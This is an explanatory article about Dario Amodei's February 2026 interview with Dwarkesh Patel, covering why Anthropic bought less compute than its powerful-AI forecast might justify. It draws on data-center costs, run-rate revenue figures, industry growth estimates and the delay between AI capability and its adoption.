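# Dario Amodei on why Anthropic did not buy more compute despite expecting powerful AI within a few years (February 2026)

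## The February 2026 interview and how AI companies buy compute

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He started it in 2021 with his sister Daniela, now its president, and several colleagues. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' interests against a public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast of long interviews, many about AI.

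In the 13 February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why a company that expects AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners within one to three years does not buy the biggest data center it can get. Amodei answered that a company has to order computing power a year or two ahead, but the revenue could come years after the technology, even if the technology arrives on schedule. He said a company goes bankrupt if the revenue arrives a year later than it planned for when ordering. So Anthropic buys less than its most optimistic forecast calls for, and accepts that it may have more customers than it can serve.

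Amodei had already stressed Anthropic's "responsible" approach to compute in a December 2025 interview with DealBook, the New York Times's business news service. The day after the February interview, Ma (2026) reported on it for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* and called Anthropic's plans cautious compared with those of the big technology companies. Whether "cautious" is the right word depends on what Amodei was predicting and what a company commits to when it signs a contract for compute.

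### The "country of geniuses in a data center"

Amodei defined "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition in full. The term refers to a model, probably similar in form to today's, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything a remote worker can, including text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

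The "country" refers to how many copies of the model can run at once. The chips that trained the model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

Patel read out a shorter version, which he attributed to Anthropic as a prediction for late 2026 or early 2027. It describes an AI that can navigate the interfaces people use for digital work, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, and interface with the physical world. Amodei correctly replied that the description came from his essay, but the short version sets an easier target because matching a Nobel winner is enough and the millions of copies are left out. That omission matters in an argument about compute because a single model running on a modest number of chips could meet the short version, while millions of copies would fill enormous data centers.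 Amodei was clear that nothing of the kind existed yet, and he called his date a hunch.

### What compute is, and what a gigawatt of it costs

Compute is computing capacity, which for AI companies mostly means specialised chips in data centers. They use it for training and inference. In training, the chips process vast amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, such as when a customer asks Claude to fix a piece of software and the chips calculate the reply. Customers pay for inference, so training earns nothing until there is a model to sell.

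Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built with Anthropic as the main user, gives an idea of the scale. Amazon links 64 of its Trainium2 chips into one machine, then connects thousands of these machines across several sites. The project opened in late 2025 with nearly half a million chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. The same chips handle both training and inference. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that most of the chips running Claude were doing inference.

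Chips vary widely in speed, so the industry often measures compute by the electricity it draws. One gigawatt is a billion watts. The largest Rainier campus, near New Carlisle, Indiana, will eventually draw 2.2 gigawatts, which DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) equates with the needs of about 1.6 million homes. At that rate, one gigawatt would supply around 700,000 homes. Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026.

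TechInformed gives an industry estimate of about $50 billion to build a gigawatt of compute, chips included, while Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year. The two figures are roughly consistent. Spread over five years, the period Amodei uses in his own examples, $50 billion comes to $10 billion a year, and the buyer also has to cover electricity, upkeep and the owner's profit.

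### Who builds it, and how far ahead

AI companies have mostly rented their compute, mainly from the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build data centers, fill them with chips and sell access. Anthropic's budget looks careful next to theirs. Ma lists capital spending plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon and up to $185 billion at Google's parent, Alphabet. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, called GPUs, and sells them widely. Google and Amazon also design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Claude runs on all three kinds of chip, which gives Anthropic more suppliers to choose from.

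AI companies also use data center developers, which find sites and power and build for a particular customer. Anthropic's main partner of this sort is Fluidstack, a British firm. Fluidstack relies on other companies in turn, so one announcement can involve several layers of contractors. For example, Lockwood, whose website catalogues large AI sites, notes that Hut 8 signed a deal to supply Fluidstack with 245 megawatts for Anthropic's use.

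Before a data center can open, somebody has to secure land and power, put up the buildings, install the cooling and wait for the chips. Amodei put the time needed to build and reserve one at "a year or two", and Amazon's project in New Carlisle, Indiana, suggests that he was not exaggerating. Construction began there in September 2024, and seven of the thirty planned buildings were running within seven months. DataCenterNews dates full operation to October 2025, 13 months after construction began, which people in the business regarded as remarkably quick. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject* puts the choice of site in late 2022, almost three years before the opening.

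A company that signed for new capacity in February 2026 was ordering for 2027 or early 2028, so it had to guess what its customers would want by then. It could instead rent existing capacity at short notice, but this short-term compute costs more and is available only if someone has capacity to spare.

Data center owners do not want to spend tens of billions of dollars on a tenant who might leave, so they ask for a commitment, which is a contract to pay for future compute. Anthropic's commitments run from one to twenty years, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The buyer often owes the full amount even if its customers go elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised however little its AI is used, while many of its customers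 can cut back or quit with little or no notice. For example, a buyer that commits to one gigawatt at $12 billion a year for five years would still owe $48 billion if demand collapsed after the first year.

Some announced figures are binding purchases of this kind, but others are ceilings ("up to one gigawatt") or only plans to build. Press releases tend to combine the three, so a headline total is a poor guide to what a company would owe in a bad year.

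### Run-rate revenue and Anthropic's growth

The money for these bills has to come from investors or customers, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing very fast. Amodei told Patel that it went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added "another few billion" in January 2026 alone.

These figures are run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a rise of several billion dollars in one month does not mean Anthropic took in that much extra money that month. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve. Two days later, Willison (2026) reproduced a description of Anthropic's slightly different formula by the Reuters columnist Karen Kwok, who attributed it to an unnamed source. That formula takes the last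 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times monthly subscription income. As an invented example, $600 million of usage sales and $100 million of subscriptions would give $7.8 billion plus $1.2 billion, a run rate of $9 billion.

Amodei's yearly figures match the run rates at the turn of each year, which the investment firm InterCapital puts at about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025.

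For a company growing this fast, the run rate far exceeds revenue for the calendar year. If Anthropic's run rate had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion at a constant percentage pace during 2025, the company would have taken in only about $3.6 billion that year. The prospectus for its stock market listing supports this. Kahn reports from it that revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Both measures are legitimate, but last year's revenue is a poor guide to what a company growing tenfold can afford next year, and the run rate is accurate only if the latest month's revenue repeats for a year.

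### Anthropic's position in February 2026

The day before the interview appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and that its revenue run rate had reached $14 billion. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) counted the round among the largest private funding rounds in tech history. Five months earlier, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, with a run rate of just over $5 billion.

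Anthropic had also made large compute deals already. Besides Project Rainier, where Amazon expected Claude to be using more than a million chips by the end of 2025, it had announced three that autumn:

- On 23 October, Google Cloud (2025) and Anthropic announced an expansion worth "tens of billions of dollars". It gave Anthropic access to as many as one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due to come online in 2026.
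- On 12 November, Anthropic (2025) said that it would spend $50 billion on data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, opening in stages through 2026. This was the first big construction project that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through a cloud company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).
- On 18 November, Anthropic (2025) committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more. In the same announcement Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, so some of the money would travel in a circle.

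The last two come to $80 billion, and Google's "tens of billions" brings the total to roughly $100 billion. Part of that is a building plan, and the payments are spread over years, but the total is still about eleven times Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of 2025. A company that expected its revenue to stay flat could not have signed such deals. Anthropic was cautious only compared with what its own forecast seemed to justify, or with what one competitor was doing.

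That competitor was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2025 it announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts, though much about the deals was unclear, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. The same article gives Anthropic's reported plan as at least ten gigawatts over the next few years. At $50 billion a gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion to build. Amodei told Fortune in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

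At that point he had neither. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a leaked audited statement that puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. The revenue figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's $9–10 billion, which is a run rate. Assuming steady growth, Anthropic's revenue for the same year would have been about $3.6 billion. OpenAI's was between three and four times that, and it was planning about three times as much compute as Anthropic.

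## Does expecting powerful AI soon mean buying all the compute one can?

Patel based his argument on Amodei's own forecast of Nobel-level AI within one to three years, and mentioned Anthropic's competitors only in passing. He reasoned that such AI would do work worth trillions of dollars a year, and that whoever owned it could collect a good part of that. Because the AI runs on compute, he argued, a company that believes this should want the largest data center it can get, and holding back would make sense only for someone with a more moderate forecast.

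Patel estimated human wages at about $50 trillion a year to show how much the work might be worth. Amodei had offered $5 trillion of compute, or $1 trillion a year for five years, as an example of a purchase no company could survive getting wrong. Patel replied that he would happily spend the $5 trillion if the compute ran an actual country of human geniuses. That isn't absurd on his wage figure, because $1 trillion a year is only 2% of it.

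Amodei's main defence was that customers take time to adopt even excellent technology. Patel thought the owner of the AI geniuses could do without these customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use them, the geniuses could start their own companies. A drug company founded this way would still have to run clinical trials, but Patel noted that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and he allowed a year for the trials. The owner could also put the geniuses to work on AI research, which needs no outside customers.

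The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the owner can collect the money. Wages are high partly because skilled people are scarce, and millions of artificial geniuses would end the scarcity. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel supposed that one gigawatt could run about a million AI white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, they would do $100 billion of work a year, roughly seven to ten times what the gigawatt costs. His guest Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, answered that a million new software engineers would push down the price of a software engineer. He also said that most of the value from AI so far had gone to its users, such as the trading firm Jane Street, rather than to the AI companies. If the owner could charge only a tenth of the human wage, the gigawatt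 would barely cover its cost.

Using compute for AI research avoids the problem of falling prices, but it brings in no money until somebody buys the improved AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion a year. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Competition is a different reason to buy, since a company may need extra compute to keep up even when that compute earns little. Amodei agreed that there was some gain, but he thinks extra research compute has diminishing returns, and he returned to the risk of going bankrupt first.

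### How sure Amodei was

Amodei gave different odds for different dates, and put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He thought 95% was about as high as anyone could go, because an event such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories could delay everything by a decade. He took off another five points for work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same conversation, he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%".

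Amodei put the odds of powerful AI arriving within one to three years at roughly 50/50 and called this a hunch. He was more confident about coding, where he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years, barring disasters.

Amodei was more confident about revenue, and found it hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and it takes two more years for revenue to reach the trillions.

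So Amodei saw only about a 50% chance that such AI would arrive in one to three years. Counting from February 2026, his odds leave about a 40% chance that it arrives between early 2029 and early 2036, and a 10% chance that it takes longer. A company that signs contracts it can pay for only if the AI arrives by early 2029 would, by his odds, fail about half the time. In most of those cases, the AI would still arrive by early 2036, too late to save the company. To have a 90% chance of still being in business when the AI arrives, a company would have to be able to pay its bills for ten years without it.

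A larger prize changes this less than one might expect. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives the share of your money to stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. The share is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*, where *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit on each dollar staked. With a 50% chance of winning ten dollars for every dollar staked, the share is 45%. If the prize rises to a thousand dollars, the share is still just under 50%. Buying compute differs somewhat from such a bet, because the buyer can still use the chips to serve today's customers if powerful AI arrives late. An investor with shares in a hundred companies might also want each of them to take bigger risks than its chief executive would. But Patel's $50 trillion prize doesn't make powerful AI more likely to arrive on time.

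Patel then said that if the geniuses were one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei had just said that nobody could produce that much for mid-2027, but 2029 left more time. He had earlier called even three years only a 50/50 guess. This time he argued that the industry was already on course to build about what Patel was asking for.

### The industry's total and Anthropic's share

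Amodei estimated the industry's annual compute costs in his head. He started with the 10–15 gigawatts he expected it to build in 2026, roughly tripled that amount each year, and multiplied by his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt.

| Year | Gigawatts built that year | Yearly cost of those gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | about 100 | $1–1.5 trillion |
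| 2029 | about 300 | $3–4.5 trillion |

Amodei's price range per gigawatt is reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site owned by a big American cloud company costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the servers last only three years. With an owner's profit added, these estimates fit his range.

Amodei said this would come to "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", as Patel predicted. His figures reach multiple trillions only in 2029, but his assumptions imply a higher cost, because the figures count only the gigawatts added each year and the older ones have to be paid for too. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Adding those to the capacity Amodei expected from 2026 onwards gives more than 470 gigawatts by the end of 2029, at a cost of roughly $5–7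 trillion a year.

Patel pointed out that those gigawatts were for the whole industry. An industry can survive a wrong forecast that would bankrupt one company in it. If the demand comes two years late, some owners will go bankrupt and others will take over their data centers cheaply. Amazon and Google can also rely on their other businesses. Even with a correct forecast for the industry, Anthropic wouldn't know how much of the total it could safely order.

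Patel therefore estimated the compute of Anthropic alone. If it kept tripling, he said, Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing about $100 billion a year. He compared this with the $200 billion market he understood Amodei to expect in 2028. Amodei declined to give exact numbers for Anthropic but said "these numbers are too small". He didn't say whether he meant the gigawatts, the annual cost or the size of the market.

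He seems to have been right about the gigawatts and the dollars, at least. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Tripling each year from there would give more than 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and nearly 38 a year later. In August, Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to finish 2026 with more than five gigawatts, which would more than triple its capacity in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that spending was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, it would pass a yearly rate of $100 billion around the spring of 2027.

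Anthropic could grow this fast partly because it started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% of the total within five. After that they can't grow much faster than the industry, so Anthropic's later growth depends on whether Amodei's tripling is realistic.

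### Whether the industry triples every year

When Amodei spoke, the available evidence supported him. Epoch AI had estimated that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its October 2026 estimate was lower, with the computing power added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, tripling annually multiplies computing power by 27, while growing 2.5-fold annually multiplies it by about 16.

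These are estimates of computing power, and Amodei was counting gigawatts. New chips do more work per watt than old ones, so gigawatts should grow more slowly than computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before a data center switches them on. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even so, it would be odd for gigawatts to triple while computing power grew 2.5-fold.

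Figures for electricity and spending suggest slower growth too. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, wrote that the power data centers need had been roughly doubling every year. The International Energy Agency, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expected the capital spending of five large technology companies to rise by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion in 2025. If a gigawatt costs about the same each year, tripling the gigawatts would require spending to rise by 200%.

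In August, Dylan Patel forecast that the industry would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. His figure is at least twice Amodei's for 2026 but only about a third of Amodei's for 2029. Together with the 30 gigawatts of older chips, Patel's additions make about 275 gigawatts by the end of 2029, which would cost $2.7–4.2 trillion a year at Amodei's prices. That is close to Amodei's own estimate of $3–4.5 trillion. Amodei's growth rate was probably too high, but he also started from too low a figure and left out the older capacity, so the errors roughly cancel.

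This agreement depends on a forecast from someone very optimistic about the industry. The IEA expected the electricity used by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. That looks too cautious, since the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that this electricity use rose 50% in 2025. But if the IEA's forecast were right, the industry would be far below 275 gigawatts in 2029.

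Money may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It argued that once the leading companies have taken up most of the available compute, they can keep quadrupling their own compute only if the industry more than doubles its spending every year, which it thought would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Amodei's tripling has the same difficulty. Investors would have to put up trillions by 2029, and they are likely to do so only if AI is already earning enormous sums or they feel sure that it soon will. When Amodei explained why Anthropic could not simply buy more compute, he said he was unsure when that revenue would arrive.

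### What Anthropic's spending says about its beliefs

Patel told Amodei that Anthropic's restraint in buying compute made sense to him, because he thought a country of geniuses was hard to build and still a long way off. Two months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He was puzzled that Amodei showed the same restraint while expecting a country of geniuses so soon. He said Amodei's position would also suit a person who thought the world was ten years away from earning trillions of dollars from AI.

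"That's just not my view," Amodei replied, and then made his prediction of trillions in revenue before 2030. Many listeners thought Patel was trying to goad him into a reckless bet. Patel complained about this in the spring, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, and said he had only meant that Amodei's statements were inconsistent with one another.

Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's purchases are less inconsistent than Patel thought. Someone can expect powerful AI soon and still refuse to risk the company on a roughly even chance of being right. But there is a good narrower point, which Amodei's denial doesn't answer, that Anthropic's purchases would also suit someone expecting a long wait. He told Patel that he decided how much compute to buy by looking at Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. A chief executive with the same sales figures who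 expected to wait ten years for powerful AI might have placed much the same orders. Amodei also said that things would have to go "pretty badly" before Anthropic was in financial trouble, so the company was evidently not relying on powerful AI to pay for what it had bought.

One commentator on the interview concluded that Amodei sounded more confident than his business decisions reflected, but also said that Anthropic may have been unable to buy more. This is surely true of the largest sums. Investors had just valued the whole company at $380 billion, and $5 trillion is about thirteen times that. Suppliers won't build a data center for a tenant who obviously can't pay. Dylan Patel said that for about four months they refused to sign even with OpenAI because they didn't think it had the money, and that they changed their minds after it raised more.

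Short of those extremes, though, Anthropic could probably have signed for a good deal more compute than it did. OpenAI was losing money too, and it still announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts. Dylan Patel described Anthropic as deliberately aiming below what it thought it could manage, for fear of bankruptcy. Amodei said that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players. That was generous for 2025, since Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

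## The delay between what AI can do and what it earns

Amodei's case for not buying more compute depends on when customers start paying. He told Patel that AI was following two fast exponential curves. The first is the ability of the models, and the second, which comes later, is diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy. AI companies earn their money from diffusion, so a company could forecast the technology perfectly and still open its data centers years too early.

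Amodei expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but with delays, because a company has to change its security permissions, rewrite old software and persuade its staff to work differently. The model can do some of this itself, he said, but somebody still has to tell it to. He disagreed both with people who cite the slow diffusion of technology as a reason to think AI will take a very long time to matter and with people who expect AI to improve itself so quickly that it transforms the economy almost overnight.

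Amodei had "very high conviction" that the country of geniuses would exist within a few years, which sounds firmer than the 50/50 odds he gave elsewhere in the interview for one to three years. He was less certain how long it would then take for revenue to reach the trillions. He thought it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

A five-year delay doesn't fit Amodei's other forecasts. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and the industry's revenue took five more years to reach trillions of dollars, it would get there in 2033, but he found it hard to see that happening later than 2030. His slowest plausible case allowed a two-year delay, so he evidently gave five years very little weight.

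Most of the two years is the time revenue takes to grow. Amodei thought that even a country of geniuses would not be an "infinitely compelling product". It might be good enough to increase revenue three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, from a base already in the hundreds of billions, which no company has ever managed. Starting from $200 billion, revenue would reach $2 trillion in just over two years at threefold annual growth, about 17 months at fivefold, and one year at tenfold. Revenue would be rising quickly the whole time, but a company that had ordered enough compute for $2 trillion in revenue would be paying for it from the start.

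### Medicines, vaccines and Claude Code

Amodei's main example was medicine. Even if an AI in a laboratory could work out how to cure every disease, someone would still have to make the biological discovery, manufacture the drug and get it past the regulators. Amodei expected clinical trials to go much faster than they do today, but a smarter AI could do little to shorten the time patients' bodies take to respond.

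The later steps took a long time for COVID vaccines, even though everyone was in a hurry. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Getting vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, by Amodei's count, though many poorer countries waited longer. In his extreme case, polio, a vaccine has existed for more than fifty years, and the Gates Foundation and others are still trying to wipe out the disease in the most remote places. Amodei didn't expect most uses of AI to be that hard.

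These examples are better evidence of when patients benefit than of when AI companies get paid. A drug company that rents AI to search for new medicines pays for it during the search, years before a regulator approves anything. However, it might not spend very large sums until some of the drugs had sold well, and Amodei asked how the value would be split between the drug company and the AI company. The polio example hardly applies to revenue, because a company can earn trillions without reaching its last possible customer.

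Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, is a better guide. It is easy to set up, and a programmer at a large company could in principle start using it as quickly as one at a start-up. But Amodei said that start-ups and keen individuals adopt it many months before, for example, a large company that sells food. The large company's legal, security and compliance staff have to approve it. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. If both figures describe the same company, that is almost $17,000 per developer.

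Even so, the delay was short. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, and more than half of its revenue came from enterprises. Business subscriptions had quadrupled in the first six weeks of 2026. Amodei said many large companies were taking shortcuts through their usual purchasing process. If large companies adopted a country of geniuses as quickly, the delay would be closer to one year than five.

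Other evidence from coding suggests that AI is spreading more slowly. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers. But in February 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because programmers also use other AI tools and GitHub also hosts private projects. But programmers outside Anthropic could use Claude too, so a lack of ability explains little of this large gap. One commentator on the interview called the 90% prediction clearly wrong and attributed much of the error to Amodei overestimating how fast people would adopt the tools.

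### Patel's objection that diffusion is "cope"

Patel called diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thought people blamed slow adoption when the real problem was that the model couldn't do the job.

Patel compared AI with new employees. An AI can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. A company that has tested one copy of a model also knows what it will get from the next, whereas hiring people carries a risk of adverse selection, meaning that the available candidates may be the ones other employers didn't want. Employers still hire people because they are useful. If AI could do the same work, he argued, employers should find it easier to take on, so slow adoption suggests that it can't.

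Patel had tried for years to build AI tools for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he couldn't coach them as he would a person. A human video editor spends months learning what Patel and his audience like. He was keen to use the models and still hired people, so legal reviews and cautious managers can't explain the delay in his case.

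Amodei agreed that today's models have limits. But he thought adoption took time even where the AI was good enough, and gave Claude Code as his example. This is a strong reply, because a start-up and a large company can buy the same product. If one takes months longer to adopt it, the difference can't come from what the product can do.

They also disagreed about how much it matters that models can't learn on the job. Amodei said that programmers seldom complain about this, because Claude can read a company's code and quickly pick up what a new engineer might need months to learn. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because so much of what they need to know is written down. He doubted that AI would change the world much until it could learn as a new employee does. Amodei thought existing methods were enough to bring in trillions of dollars without on-the-job learning, and saw a good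 chance that someone would solve the problem within a year or two anyway.

The commentator who faulted Amodei's coding prediction agreed with him about diffusion. The commentator thought that if all work on new models stopped today, people given ten years to adapt to existing systems would automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar computer work. If diffusion were only an excuse, the use of AI would soon level off, because everyone who could benefit would already be using it.

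The same commentator also objected to Amodei's position, saying that his predictions about AI's impact are far out of line with his predictions about its abilities. Amodei expects millions of very fast copies of a Nobel-level mind, yet he told Patel that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it seems low for what he describes. Either the copies would have a larger effect than he allows, or something will hold them back more than he has explained. His revenue forecast could still hold despite this objection. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so 10% growth would add over $10 trillion in the first year alone, and AI companies could collect trillions from that within a few years.

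Which of them is right about the cause of the delay matters a great deal to a company buying compute. By definition, a "country of geniuses" can do what a human expert can do. If missing abilities are holding revenue back, that obstacle will disappear when such AI arrives, and revenue should grow quickly. A company that trusted its forecast of the technology could then order compute to match. If offices, regulators and habits are the obstacle, most of it will still be there when the AI arrives. Claude Code shows that slow adoption causes some of the delay, but in that case it lasted months. Patel's example of video editors involves a missing ability, so it provides little evidence of how long a company would take to hire an AI that could do the job.

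### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic's sales are a good record of how fast customers take up AI when they have to pay for it. Anthropic published its February revenue run rate with its $30 billion funding round, April's with a deal for Google chips (Anthropic, 2026), and May's when it announced that it had raised another $65 billion. The March figure is from Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026), and July's is from its *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), based on Bloomberg's reporting. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculated September's and took October's from the company's amended prospectus.

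| Date in 2026 | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| 12 February | $14 billion |
| Early March | $19 billion |
| 6 April | over $30 billion |
| May | $47 billion |
| End of July | over $65 billion |
| 30 September | about $71 billion |
| 31 October | about $81 billion |

The run rate more than tripled in the three months after Amodei spoke to Patel. It then took more than five months to rise by another 72%.

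Some people doubted these numbers in the spring, including the technology writer Ed Zitron, who was very sceptical of the $30 billion. Willison answered that Anthropic had given its run rates while raising money, and that lying to investors would be securities fraud. The prospectus later supported the run rates. Anthropic's revenue from April to June, scaled up to a year, was about $46 billion, which is between the run rates for early April and the end of July.

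Quarterly revenue is a steadier measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports $16.3 billion for the first six months, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
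|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but growth had slowed sharply, in dollars as well as in percentages. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. This was the first time on record that a quarter had added less revenue than the one before it.

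To grow tenfold in a year, a company has to grow by about 78% a quarter. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the second quarter, at a pace that would multiply revenue about 36-fold over a year, and much slower in the third, at a pace of about 4.6-fold. Amodei had told Patel that he expected growth to slow "somewhat" in 2026, and it did. The third-quarter pace is still within the three- to fivefold range he thought possible for a country of geniuses, though Anthropic was starting from a smaller base.

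The slowdown does not mean that customers were losing interest. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Adding that back raises the growth rate only to 52%, so they explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic was also short of compute for much of the year, which limited how much it could sell. The run rate then rose 14% in October alone, after rising at most 9% in August and September together.

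Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying $100,000 or more also grew about twelvefold within a year, from over 950 to over 11,900. Revenue grew by almost the same factor, so the growth seems to have come from many more companies becoming large customers, as you would expect from diffusion, and not from a few companies spending far more.

Anthropic's run rate grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. Growth of tenfold a year would have brought it to about $61 billion by then. Amodei had said that the compute Anthropic bought would not be enough for "the full 10x a year".

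His uncertainty about revenue was still reasonable. On 2 November, Cape Fear Advisors made two projections of Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters from October 2026: $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing, and $193.6 billion if it continued at the third quarter's pace. The lower projection soon looked too pessimistic, because revenue would total about $81 billion even if it stayed at October's level. But the higher one is more than twice as large, although both start from the same accounts. They also cover only a year, and a company ordering a data center has to forecast further ahead than that.

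Some of the revenue may not last. Anthropic estimated that in the first nine months, 5–7% of its revenue (around $2 billion) came from customers who had broken its usage policy. It also warned investors that growth in its run rate would slow, perhaps sharply.

### Whether more code has meant more software

Patel asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was. He said that if AI had made programmers so productive, he would expect a flood of new programs and features, but he didn't see one. He also brought up a 2025 study of experienced developers working on projects they knew well. They felt more productive with AI, but Patel said they were about 20% less productive.

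Amodei said there was no such doubt inside Anthropic, where the tools clearly made people faster. He estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by a modest 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

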